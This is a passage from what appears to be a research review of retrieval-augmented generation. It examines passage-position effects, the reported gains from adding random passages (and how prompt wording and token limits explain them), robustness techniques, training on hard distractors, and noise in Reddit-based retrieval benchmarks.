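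They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited coverage of questions and its use of language models as judges. Both points are relevant to the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues, who used 500 questions per dataset and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the answers. They also had Llama-3.3-70B grade 300 of the answers, and the two graders agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Grading errors are therefore a smaller concern here than the sampling of questions.

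A recent rerun of the 20-passage test shows the sampling problem. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports 52.5 percent accuracy with the relevant passage first and 32.5 to 40.0 percent at the other four positions tested. These figures are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a sample of only 40 questions. If so, the best position would beat the next best by five questions. The paper warns against extending the result to other models or longer inputs.

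### Where position still matters

The results from natural retrieval cover lists of five and ten passages. Cuconasu and colleagues split Wikipedia into passages of up to 256 tokens, so ten of them come to at most about 2,600 tokens. These results do not rule out larger position effects in the lists of up to 100 passages that some systems use.

Tests on long inputs continue to find position effects. *HELMET* (2024), a long-input benchmark, extended the experiment of Liu and colleagues to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the answer near the end and had trouble when it was in the middle or earlier. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also describes large models as usually doing better with the answer at the end nearest the question than at the other end, with at least one exception. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark,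 accuracy on word- and paragraph-level tasks was highest with the answer near either edge and lowest with it in the middle. When filling in a missing sentence, however, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on surface cues.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found much larger drops with recent models, using school math problems hidden in filler text. With the problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens, Kimi k2.5 solved 40 percent of problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 percent and a Qwen model 4 percent. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their scores with the problem at the end alone. At 64,000 tokens, this worked for only two of the four models tested. Each score comes from 50 problems, but drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The test is harder than retrieval because the model has to find the task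 itself, whereas a RAG prompt normally states the question separately from the passages. Still, the results suggest why position may matter less in natural top-K lists, since a list that repeats a fact often has a copy in a good position.

Position should therefore matter most when a list contains one relevant passage and little that competes with it. A small company collection that states each fact once could produce such lists, as could a search with a good reranker and a large K. The controlled results apply fairly directly to these lists. For Qwen-2.5-7B with five passages, the difference between the best and worst positions was 3.7 points, and Cuconasu and colleagues found weaker position preferences in the Llama 3 models.

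Whether to put the best passages at the beginning or the end of the list has to be measured for each reader. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested questions about images by moving only the gold passage among nine retrieved distractors, and found that the readers favored the beginning, unlike most of the models in the long-text tests. Reversing a list is easy to try, but the possible gain is often a point or less, and detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 8,000 questions if a fifth of the answers change with the order.

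## Do random passages help the model?

In January 2024 Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random passages to a reader model's input could raise its accuracy by up to 35 percent. In 2026 a second group reproduced the effect but found that it disappeared when they changed the prompt and the limit on answer length.

### The 2024 experiments

For the controlled part, Cuconasu and colleagues took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with a known gold passage. They gave four small readers the gold passage along with either distracting passages, which they found with the retriever Contriever, or random ones from their collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The gold passage went first, in the middle, or last, next to the question. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. These are Llama-2-7B's accuracies with the gold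 passage last, in percent:

| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

One distracting passage lowered the reader's score by 14 points. One random passage lowered it by 8, but adding more random passages reversed the loss, and with 14 of them the reader scored 2 points higher than with the gold passage alone.

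The effect of random passages depended on the reader and on the position of the gold passage. MPT-7B's accuracy rose from 21.5 to 29.3 with four random passages. Phi-2 gained less than 2 points with two random passages and lost about 2 with eight, and Falcon-7B lost accuracy with every number of random passages tried. When the gold passage came first, 18 random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7.

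*Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the paper, attributes the 35 percent figure to the other part of the study, which used natural search results. The researchers gave Llama 2 a retriever's unedited top passages for 2,889 test questions and put random passages before them. With four passages from Contriever, the model scored 18.7. Adding 15 random passages raised the score to 25.3, a gain of 6.6 points, or about 35 percent. The gain was larger with four BM25 passages, where the score rose from 20.3 to 29.3. It was also larger when the text added to Contriever's four passages was random Reddit posts, which raised the score to 27.9, or strings of random words, which raised it to 26.3. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the input with random text.

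Cuconasu and colleagues offered a tentative explanation based on attention. Earlier research had linked very concentrated attention to degenerate output. They measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out, and found that it tripled when they added random passages to the gold one. But a longer input gives the model more text to spread attention over, so entropy could rise whether or not the answers improved. They said they could not settle the question.

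More recent research on what happens inside models suggests that irrelevant text harms accuracy. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant sentence, "Computers are useful", before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1, whereas a sentence that gave the answer raised it by 4.8. They traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average.

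### A low baseline

The starting scores in the 2024 study were low. MPT-7B answered only 21.5 percent of questions correctly when given a single passage containing the answer. With four Contriever passages, the input contained the answer for 48 percent of questions, but Llama 2 gave the answer for only 19 percent.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, suspected the experimental settings. The original study had:

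- compressed the readers to 4-bit numbers to save memory;
- fed the prompt to chat models as raw text, without the chat template, the format that marks where a user's message begins and ends;
- cut every answer off after 15 tokens;
- told the reader to extract an answer of at most five tokens, and to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained it.

The effect reproduced with these settings. Llama 2 scored 56.5 with the gold passage alone and 58.7 with 14 random passages in front of it. Adding 15 random passages to four Contriever passages raised its score from 18.7 to 26.1. Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the settings, but always put the gold passage last and used only random passages as noise.

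### Precision and newer readers

They conclude that compression was not the main cause, but their figures support this only for MPT, which rose from 17.5 to 28.1 with six random passages at 16-bit precision. Llama 2 at 16-bit precision scored 60.9 with the gold passage alone and between 41.0 and 53.6 with random passages added, so its earlier gain became a loss. In a later 16-bit run, Llama 2's accuracy stayed almost flat, at 60.9 with no random passages and 61.0 with 14. With the same number of passages, the two runs differ by as much as 12 points, possibly because the researchers switched to different software for running the models. Neither run shows a meaningful gain for Llama 2.

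Three of the four newer readers did best with the gold passage alone, even with the original prompt and token limit. Adding fourteen random passages lowered Mistral-7B's score from 75.9 to 72.4, Falcon3-7B's from 71.3 to 68.6 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 59.6 to 52.3.

Adding random passages instead raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 14.6 to 67.9. With the gold passage alone, 73.6 percent of its outputs contained a row of underscores, and 98.5 percent of those outputs were wrong. Random passages made this malfunction rarer. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown the model's score more than quadrupling with noise, without revealing the malfunction.

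### Template, token limit and instruction

Mazuryk and colleagues next changed the remaining settings one after another for the two Llama models. Each row keeps the changes from the row above, and the accuracies are in percent:

| Settings | Llama 2, gold alone | Llama 2, with 14 random | Llama 3, gold alone | Llama 3, with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
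| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

The same 14 passages raised Llama 3's accuracy by 53 points in one row and lowered it by 32 in the next.

The chat template fixed Llama 3's underscores but made both readers wordier, so the 15-token limit cut off some of their answers. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one reader began with "The answer can be found in Document" and the document's number and title, and ran out of tokens before reaching "Spanish". Cut-off answers made up 46 percent of Llama 3's errors with the gold passage alone and 74 percent with 14 random passages, which explains why noise now seemed so harmful.

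Raising the limit to 100 tokens removed most of these errors, but Llama 2 still gained 14 points from noise, more than in the original study. The remaining problem was the option to reply "NO-RES". With the gold passage alone, 51.7 percent of Llama 2's wrong answers, or about 23 percent of all its answers, contained that phrase. This reply was always wrong because the input always contained the answer.

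The reworded instruction told the reader to extract the answer from one of the documents. It set no length limit and did not mention "NO-RES". All five readers scored between 81 and 87 with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. A second rewording asked for a short answer and allowed the reader to answer that it was unsure. Scores with the gold passage alone were 3 to 11 points lower than with the first rewording. Random passages still lowered accuracy for four of the readers, but Qwen2.5 gained 2 points, which could be a weaker form of the same problem.

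The instruction also changed which reader looked best. With the original settings, Mistral beat Qwen2.5 by 16 points when given only the gold passage. With the template, the longer limit and the first new wording, Qwen2.5 was ahead by about 1 point.

### Why extra text raised the score

Random passages seem to have helped by weakening the effect of a bad instruction. Some of the original researchers found evidence for this within months. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (June 2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues tested Llama 2 and other readers on natural top-K lists. Llama 2 replied "NO-RES" less often as the number of passages grew, and the researchers suggested that a longer input might override the instructions.

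They also ran the test without the sentence about "NO-RES", keeping the questions, retriever, 4-bit compression and 15-token limit of the 2024 retrieval experiment. With four Contriever passages, deleting that sentence from the prompt raised the score of the chat version of Llama 2 from 18.6 to 27.6. This 9-point gain is larger than the 6.6 points from adding 15 random passages.

### The same flaw in natural top-K tests

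The 35 percent gain appeared on unedited search results, with the same prompt and the same 15-token answer limit, so these faults do not come from assembling the input by hand.

The flaw may be harder to notice in a natural test. When an experimenter has put the gold passage in the input, "NO-RES" is always wrong, so frequent "NO-RES" answers are an obvious warning. In a natural list, the search may have failed and "NO-RES" may be correct, so someone would have to check each question's passages to find out.

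It can also distort conclusions about how many passages to retrieve. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its chat template scored 15.7 on TriviaQA with five passages and 51.9 with eight. The share of questions with the answer in at least one passage rose only from 63 to 68 percent, so better evidence cannot explain most of the 36-point gain. Cuconasu and colleagues report that the model produced random text when the input was short. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that Llama 3 needs at least eight passages.

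The bias can also run the other way. Llama 2 answered 0.5 percent of the Natural Questions queries correctly with its chat template, the same token limit and four passages, because its answers were too wordy. The no-degradation rate described earlier would count many of those cut-off answers as harm from retrieval.

### Scoring by matching strings

All these experiments score an answer by looking for a reference answer inside it. This method can reject correct answers. When asked who the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, a reader replied "Emily Morgan" and then added "NO-RES". The gold passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but "Emily D. West" was the only accepted answer.

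String matching can also be too generous. A reader that names two candidates gets full credit if either is right, and a 100-token limit leaves much more room for this than a 15-token limit. This may explain some of the improvement from the longer limit, but Mazuryk and colleagues did not measure how much because they kept the original scoring to make their results comparable. The problem is greater with distracting passages than with random ones, since a distracting passage often supplies a plausible second candidate.

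### Distracting passages still do more harm

Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the other main finding of *The Power of Noise*, that distracting passages hurt more than random ones, under the original settings, but they did not repeat the distracting-passage experiment with the better prompts. Some of the 14 points that Llama 2 lost to a single distracting passage may come from extra "NO-RES" replies or cut-off answers, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

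Tests with other prompts and readers support the ranking. In Lee and colleagues' results for NoisyBench's three retrieval datasets, a random document lowered the score in all 21 combinations of reader and dataset, by 7.6 points on average. A hard negative written by a language model lowered it by 29 points on average and did more harm than the random document in 19 of the 21 combinations. Passages written to mislead are probably more harmful than most search results, so the gap should be smaller in practice. The 7.6-point drop also suggests that random text is not always as harmless as it was in the reworded-prompt test.

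How much worse distracting passages look depends on how the test treats a refusal. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) gave instruction-tuned readers a single irrelevant passage with questions that it classed as easy:

| Passage | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The random passage lowered accuracy more than the distracting one, but the distracting passage led to about 40 times the share of wrong answers. For a reader that should answer only from its documents, the response to the random passage was almost exactly right, yet a test that scored only accuracy would penalize it.

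### Random passages in retrieved lists

Mazuryk and colleagues tried their new prompts and the longer limit only on inputs made of the gold passage and random ones. They did not test them on the retrieved lists that had produced the 35 percent gain, and they used only Natural Questions.

Two other studies partly fill the gap. Leto and colleagues, whose prompt had no "NO-RES" option, also ran a test that added their mostly random noise to the retriever's top five passages instead of five gold ones. Mistral's accuracy fell from 37.6 to between 29.8 and 35.3, depending on which tenth of the similarity ranking the noise came from. But they put the noise after the useful passages, next to the question, while the 2024 gains came from noise placed before the useful passages.

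*URAG* (2026), a benchmark of model accuracy and certainty, added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones. Accuracy fell sharply for most of the RAG methods on two of three test sets. It held up on the third, where the model already did well without retrieval.

Neither study reran the 2024 retrieval experiment with a sound prompt. A rerun would use the same 2,889 questions and the same lists, with the random passages in front, the chat template on, a longer limit and no "NO-RES". The gain from random passages would probably vanish there too, because deleting a single sentence from the prompt could match much of it.

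## Do robustness methods that work on mixtures work on retrieved passages?

Papers that propose a remedy for retrieval noise often test it on a mixture. To test its method, which scores retrieved text token by token and filters it, *ReFilter* replaces 33 or 66 percent of the retrieved text with random text from medical Wikipedia pages. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds up to eight irrelevant passages to five relevant ones. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses both random and false passages. All three report that their remedies help. But random passages are usually mild noise, so a remedy that handles them may do little about the irrelevant passages that a retriever returns.

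### Seven techniques on three datasets

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, compared seven techniques that change how a model uses a passage. They ran them on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, though not every technique works with every model:

- Prompting picks the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty inputs.
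- Multi-agent uses separate calls to the model to judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer follows it, and then corrects the answer.
- PH3 +context switches off attention heads that recall facts from training, so the model leans on the passage.
- PH3 +memory switches off heads that copy from the passage, so the model leans on its memory.
- ACD and COIECD compare the model's word probabilities with and without the passage. ACD is meant to resist irrelevant passages, and COIECD to follow passages that contradict the model's memory.

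Each question comes with a single passage, which can be gold, irrelevant, or "conflicting", meaning it contradicts the model's memorized answer. The three datasets differ in how artificial the passages are. CounterFact consists of one-sentence facts. For the prompt "The White Stripes originated in", the gold passage gives Detroit, the conflicting one gives Bristol, and the irrelevant one is about a Japanese comic. For Natural Questions, the gold passages are real Wikipedia paragraphs, and the irrelevant ones are the closest-matching other paragraphs from the same page. DRUID pairs real claims with evidence from the web.

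Gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages each make up a third of the CounterFact and Natural Questions tests. DRUID's test set is 43.5 percent gold, 56.1 percent conflicting and 0.4 percent irrelevant. It has only about 17 examples with irrelevant passages, so a single answer changes a model's score on them by 6 points.

With a gold or conflicting passage, a model scores a point if its answer matches the passage. With an irrelevant one, it scores a point if it gives the same answer as it did without any passage. The largest gains came on conflicting passages. These are the average scores before and after applying each technique, over the models that Hagström and colleagues tried it on:

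| Technique | Models | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11 | 46.4 → 97.0 | 55.8 → 56.1 | 36.2 → 36.2 |
| PH3 +context | 6 | 49.9 → 85.2 | 52.7 → 51.9 | 29.9 → 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 47.8 → 69.7 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 30.3 → 11.6 |

Prompting gained 51 points on CounterFact and nothing on the other two datasets. Fine-tuning gained 22 points on CounterFact and lost 19 on DRUID. PH3 +context gained 8.5 points on DRUID, but nearly all of the gain came from two Qwen models, which became worse at using gold passages. Hagström and colleagues tuned the techniques' settings on examples from each dataset separately, so the techniques had a fair chance to adapt.

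The paper reports that every model that did not already have a perfect score rose to nearly 100 on CounterFact under all three techniques. Its results support this for prompting, but fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only from 4.9 to 18.0.

### A weak starting point

Some of the CounterFact gain comes from a poor baseline. The default prompt for CounterFact was just the sentence to complete, while the prompts for the other datasets had instructions and worked examples. A better prompt raised the share of conflicting passages that GPT-4.1 mini followed from 2.6 percent to 100 percent. Hagström and colleagues ask whether some techniques help only when the prompt is bad. The same question applies to the gains from random passages in *The Power of Noise*.

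CounterFact's conflicting passages are false, so a model that follows them gives false answers. As GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 2.6 to 100, its accuracy against the true facts fell from 95.3 percent to zero. As with PRGB and RGB, this is an improvement only if the system is supposed to trust its documents.

CUB therefore shows that gains on CounterFact do not carry over to the other datasets, but artificial passages may not be the only cause, because the prompts, tasks and passage lengths also differ. The conflicting passages for Natural Questions are also partly artificial, because the researchers replaced the answer in a real paragraph. On DRUID, many of the "conflicting" passages don't settle the claim, so the right response is to decline to judge it. Since each input has only one passage, CUB does not test how any technique handles a retrieved list.

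### Higher robustness, similar accuracy

The irrelevant passages for Natural Questions are closer to a retriever's mistakes than the random facts in CounterFact. ACD and the multi-agent method both made models much more likely to stick to their original answer when given one. The table shows how the average scores on Natural Questions changed, in points:

| Technique | Models | Kept its original answer (irrelevant passage) | Correct (irrelevant passage) | Correct (gold passage) |
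|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 8 | +16.6 | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Multi-agent | 6 | +23.2 | −2.2 | −4.3 |

The multi-agent method raised the robustness score by 23 points but lowered accuracy. One reason is that the score rewards a model for keeping its original answer even if that answer was wrong. Another is that some of the "irrelevant" passages were useful. In 244 cases, about 14 percent, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Teaching a model to ignore such passages raises its robustness score but leads to fewer correct answers.

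Hagström and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off throughout. Techniques that helped with irrelevant passages tended to hurt with relevant ones, and vice versa, so the overall gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero. As with SKR on Magic Mushroom, whether a technique is worth using depends on how often the search fails. With conflicting passages excluded, ACD would raise accuracy on Natural Questions only if at least 48 percent of passages were irrelevant.

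### How retrieved evidence differs

DRUID comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024), which compared synthetic passages with retrieved ones. The dataset pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with up to five pieces of evidence each. One piece is the fact-checkers' own summary, and the others are paragraphs from Google and Bing results that a reranker chose as the best matches. Crowd workers labeled all 5,490 claim-evidence pairs by whether the evidence is relevant and whether it supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient.

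About half of the automatically retrieved evidence in DRUID had no clear stance or was not enough to judge the claim. The evidence in the synthetic datasets is always enough to reach a verdict, so testing only on them doesn't show how a robustness method handles partial evidence, the most common kind in DRUID.

To compare how readers use evidence, Hagström and colleagues devised a score called accumulated context usage (ACU). The reader judges a claim as True, False or None, once without the evidence and once with it. Let *P(t)* be the probability that the reader gives to verdict *t* without the evidence, and *P(t | E)* the probability with it. The change is scaled by how far the probability could have moved:

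*Δ(t)* = (*P(t | E)* − *P(t)*) / (1 − *P(t)*) if the probability rose, and

*Δ(t)* = (*P(t | E)* − *P(t)*) / *P(t)* if it fell.

ACU is the average of *D(t)* × *Δ(t)* over the three verdicts, where *D(t)* is 1 for the verdict the evidence supports and −1 for the other two. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose, for example, that the evidence refutes a claim, and the reader's probabilities change like this:

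| Verdict | Without evidence | With evidence | *Δ* | *D* × *Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The ACU is 0.5, so the reader moved halfway to full agreement with the evidence. A negative score means the reader moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call "context-repulsion".

On two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B made much more use of supporting evidence than of refuting evidence. Refuting evidence often pushed them the wrong way, an effect called context-repulsion that was rare on DRUID. A method that reduces context-repulsion could therefore do very well on ConflictQA, where language models wrote the claims and much of the evidence, but help little in a real system.

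The synthetic datasets also exaggerate conflicts with the reader's memory. Llama's verdict from memory contradicted 97 percent of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71 percent of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58 percent of the supporting evidence in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which seems inconsistent with the 58 percent figure. The comparison also mixes supporting and refuting evidence. Ordinary questions probably produce fewer conflicts than DRUID, because people tend to fact-check claims that are disputed.

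Some patterns that could suggest a robustness method appear only in synthetic data. On ConflictQA, the more words a claim shared with the supporting evidence, the more Llama relied on that evidence. On DRUID this correlation was low, as it was for most single features of the evidence. Rewriting evidence to repeat the question's words might therefore look promising on ConflictQA but help little elsewhere. However, DRUID is a fact-checking dataset and the study tested only two readers, so its findings may not all hold for question answering.

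### Selecting the relevant passages first

One remedy is to have the reader pick out the relevant passages before it answers. Earlier work on System 2 Attention found that this helped when researchers injected noise into the input. Cao and colleagues tried a similar two-step prompt on lists of 5 to 100 retrieved passages, and it did not make the readers more robust. They suggest that a real retriever's mistakes are harder to recognize than injected noise.

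CUB's figures support this explanation. Its multi-agent method includes a step in which the model judges whether the passage is relevant, and Hagström and colleagues reported how often six models got that judgment right:

| Passage | CounterFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 99.4 to 100% | 26 to 59% |
| Gold | 98.6 to 100% | 81 to 95% |

The models rejected nearly every random fact but only 40 percent, on average, of the irrelevant paragraphs from the right Wikipedia page. Some of those paragraphs were useful after all, but excluding every doubtful case would raise the average to at most 47 percent.

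These rates would make selection nearly useless in a noisy list. Given one relevant passage and nine irrelevant ones from the same pages, a model with the average rates would keep five or six of the irrelevant passages, probably including the most misleading, and would discard the relevant one for about 8 percent of questions. The same step would work almost perfectly in a test on random passages.

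Cao and colleagues' other remedy was to have the model draft an answer from memory, then answer again with the draft and the passages in the prompt. This consistently raised robustness, but it seemed to limit the best accuracy a model could reach at any list length.

Both results make sense if the draft anchors the final answer. A correct draft then protects the reader from misleading passages, but a wrong one makes it harder for good passages to correct the answer. The no-degradation rate measures only the protection, because it counts only cases where the reader had the correct answer and lost it.

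Cao and colleagues estimated that Mistral-Large and o3-mini would be about 12 points more accurate with passages if they had no such losses. Drafting could achieve that full gain only if the model correctly chose when to abandon its draft.

### Training on hard distractors

Synthetic noise can also be used to train a reader. It then only has to make the reader better on natural lists, even if it doesn't resemble what a retriever returns. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a training set for a model that summarizes retrieved passages. If a question has *N* passages with evidence, each one has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of being replaced with a false version. That puts about one false passage in a typical list, which is probably far more than a Wikipedia search returns. This rate would exaggerate the problem in a test, but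 it may be useful for training.

Amiraz and colleagues compared this kind of training with training on ordinary search results. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages, in one of three ways:

- the top five from a dense retriever;
- the top five after reranking;
- a "hard" list of the most misleading passages they could find or have Claude write, with one relevant passage in half of the lists and none in the other half.

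They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, and tested all of them on other questions with lists of all three types. Overall, the copy trained on hard lists answered 49.4 percent of the Natural Questions test correctly, compared with 46.9 and 47.0 percent for the other two. Their appendix breaks these scores down by type of test list:

| Training lists | Search results | Reranked results | Hard lists | Overall |
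|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 |
| Search results | **54.9** | 54.4 | 39.1 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 53.6 | **55.9** | 39.1 | 47.0 |
| Hard lists | 51.8 | 50.8 | **47.6** | **49.4** |

Models trained on hard lists scored 3 to 5 points lower on natural lists than models trained on ordinary results. Their overall lead comes entirely from the hard test lists. Amiraz and colleagues describe the test as a balanced mixture of the three types of list, but the overall scores match the breakdown only if hard lists make up about half of it. If each type made up a third, the lead over models trained on reranked results would shrink from 2.4 points to about 0.5.

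Hard training mainly helped when the list contained no relevant passage. On plain search results, it raised accuracy on such lists from 10.0 to 16.7 percent compared with training on search results, but lowered accuracy on lists with a relevant passage from 66.9 to 61.1 percent. Hard training would therefore give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 46 percent of lists lacked a relevant passage. Only about 21 percent did in this test, and adding back the questions that Amiraz and colleagues dropped because their search found nothing relevant would raise that to about 24 percent.

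The case for hard training is better with a smaller reader and unfamiliar questions. Amiraz and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B and tested both models on three datasets that they had not used for training. These are the average accuracies on natural lists, with and without reranking, over all four datasets:

| Training lists | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.1 | 56.7 |
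| Search results | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Reranked results | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| Hard lists | 56.1 | 60.1 |

Hard training beat no training for both readers, so some of what they learned carried over to natural lists. For the smaller reader, hard training was about as good as ordinary training overall, and up to 5 points better on WebQuestions. For the larger reader, training on plain search results was better than hard training on all four datasets, with or without reranking.

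It is also unclear how much the misleading passages themselves contributed. Half of the hard training lists had no relevant passage, but the correct answer was still the target, which teaches the reader to fall back on its memory. Lists of search results probably lacked a relevant passage much less often. Training on ordinary search results with the relevant passage removed from half of the lists could separate the two effects. Falling back on memory is also wrong for a system that is supposed to answer only from its documents.

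### Training search agents

The largest reported benefit of synthetic noise comes from an experiment on search agents. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGShaper*, had a language model explore Wikipedia, gather linked facts and write misleading documents about them. These came in four types:

- a near-duplicate with the wrong date or version, such as a 2025 financial report for a question about 2024;
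- a false shortcut that skips a step in the reasoning;
- a fragment that holds only part of the answer;
- an opinion that contradicts the facts.

A language model then wrote questions from this material. A "teacher" agent, built on the same model that had explored Wikipedia, answered them by searching. The search tool added two misleading documents to the teacher's first set of results. After that it did so about half the time, but never twice in a row. Tao and colleagues kept the runs that reached the right answer and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them, so that it would learn how the teacher recovered from bad results.

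They tested it on four question-answering datasets with ordinary search and no added noise. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, apart from small differences in formatting. These are the averages after training on 4,500 examples:

| Training data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGShaper | 48.8 | 59.8 |
| RAGShaper without misleading documents | 33.8 | 51.6 |
| Questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset | 42.3 | 58.0 |

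Removing the misleading documents from RAGShaper's training data lowered exact match by 15 points. This is direct evidence that noise written for training can help with natural search results, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Training on existing datasets, which also had no misleading documents written for them, gave a score 8.5 points higher than training on RAGShaper's data without them. RAGShaper's reduced data was therefore probably poor for other reasons too. RAGShaper chooses which facts to build questions from partly by counting documents, including the misleading ones, so removing them probably changed the questions.

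RAGShaper's advantage over the existing datasets was 6.5 points in exact match but only 1.8 in F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, so some of the gain may come from giving answers in the expected form. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average advantage in exact match was 5.5 points, but on Natural Questions the existing datasets led to a slightly higher score, 33.5 against 33.1.

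## How the corpus, the questions and the search system change natural noise

Most of the natural top-K tests described so far search Wikipedia with well-formed questions from public datasets. Researchers often call this setting realistic, and it is realistic for a system that answers trivia questions from an encyclopedia. The noise is different when a system searches a discussion forum or company filings, or when its users misspell words. The main objection to the natural design is that natural noise varies between settings, so there is no single kind to measure.

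### Reddit instead of Wikipedia

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built a benchmark called RAGuard, in which the reader decides whether a political claim is true or false and the corpus consists of Reddit posts. They made it in three steps:

1. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. They reduced its six-point scale of verdicts to true and false, leaving out the intermediate ones.
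2. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote search keywords, and the researchers took the top ten posts from a Google search of Reddit.
3. GPT-4 judged the claim with one post as its only context. The researchers labeled the post "supporting" if GPT-4 got the verdict right, "misleading" if it got it wrong, and "unrelated" if it found the post no help.

Of the 16,331 posts, 16 percent are supporting, 11 percent misleading and 73 percent unrelated, which here means on topic but uninformative. Only 36 percent of the claims have a supporting post.

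Eight readers then judged the claims, with a prompt warning that the posts might be unrelated or wrong. These are their accuracies in percent, where guessing would score about 50:

| Input | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 74.5 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Top post from search | 70.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| Top five posts from search | 68.6 | 65.9 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
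| Posts collected for the claim | 52.6 | 53.2 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| Misleading posts only | 36.0 | 46.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

All eight readers did worse with retrieved posts than with none. With the top five posts from the search, they lost 4.6 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.5 to 12 points. Only the second and third rows are natural top-K tests. In the last two rows, the experimenters chose the posts themselves instead of using the search, so these are controlled mixtures, even though Reddit users wrote the text.

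The 28-point loss with misleading posts is harder to interpret. Those posts had already led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the claims were probably harder than average. Accuracy on the same claims without posts would be a fairer baseline. GPT-4 might also have misjudged some of the claims whatever the post contained. When other models relabeled a sample of the posts, they mostly agreed with GPT-4 (kappa = 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash), which suggests that the labels are not specific to GPT-4.

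Llama 2 scored 37.2 percent when it used CRAG with the posts collected for each claim, compared with 50.6 percent from memory. CRAG checks retrieved passages and was the remedy that did best in one Magic Mushroom scenario. Here it turned to a web search in 70 percent of cases, and general sources such as Wikipedia had little useful information on political claims. However, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues did not compare CRAG with plain Llama 2 on the same posts, so the result doesn't show whether CRAG reduced the damage from the posts or added to it.

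They also gave 64 claims to four people. The two who knew little about politics did better with the posts than without them, and the two with doctoral-level training did well either way. Four people are too few to estimate the gap between humans and models.

### Why readers look robust on Wikipedia

Every model that Cao and colleagues tested on Wikipedia scored above 80 percent for robustness. Both results can be true because the studies differ in several ways.

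Wikipedia often states a fact in several places, and its editors try to remove false statements, whereas people on Reddit, which RAGuard searches, argue. The search found no supporting post for nearly two-thirds of RAGuard's claims. The claims are also harder because they come from PolitiFact, which checks statements that people dispute. RAGuard's corpus leaves out PolitiFact's own articles, which would settle the claims, while DRUID includes the fact-checkers' summaries.

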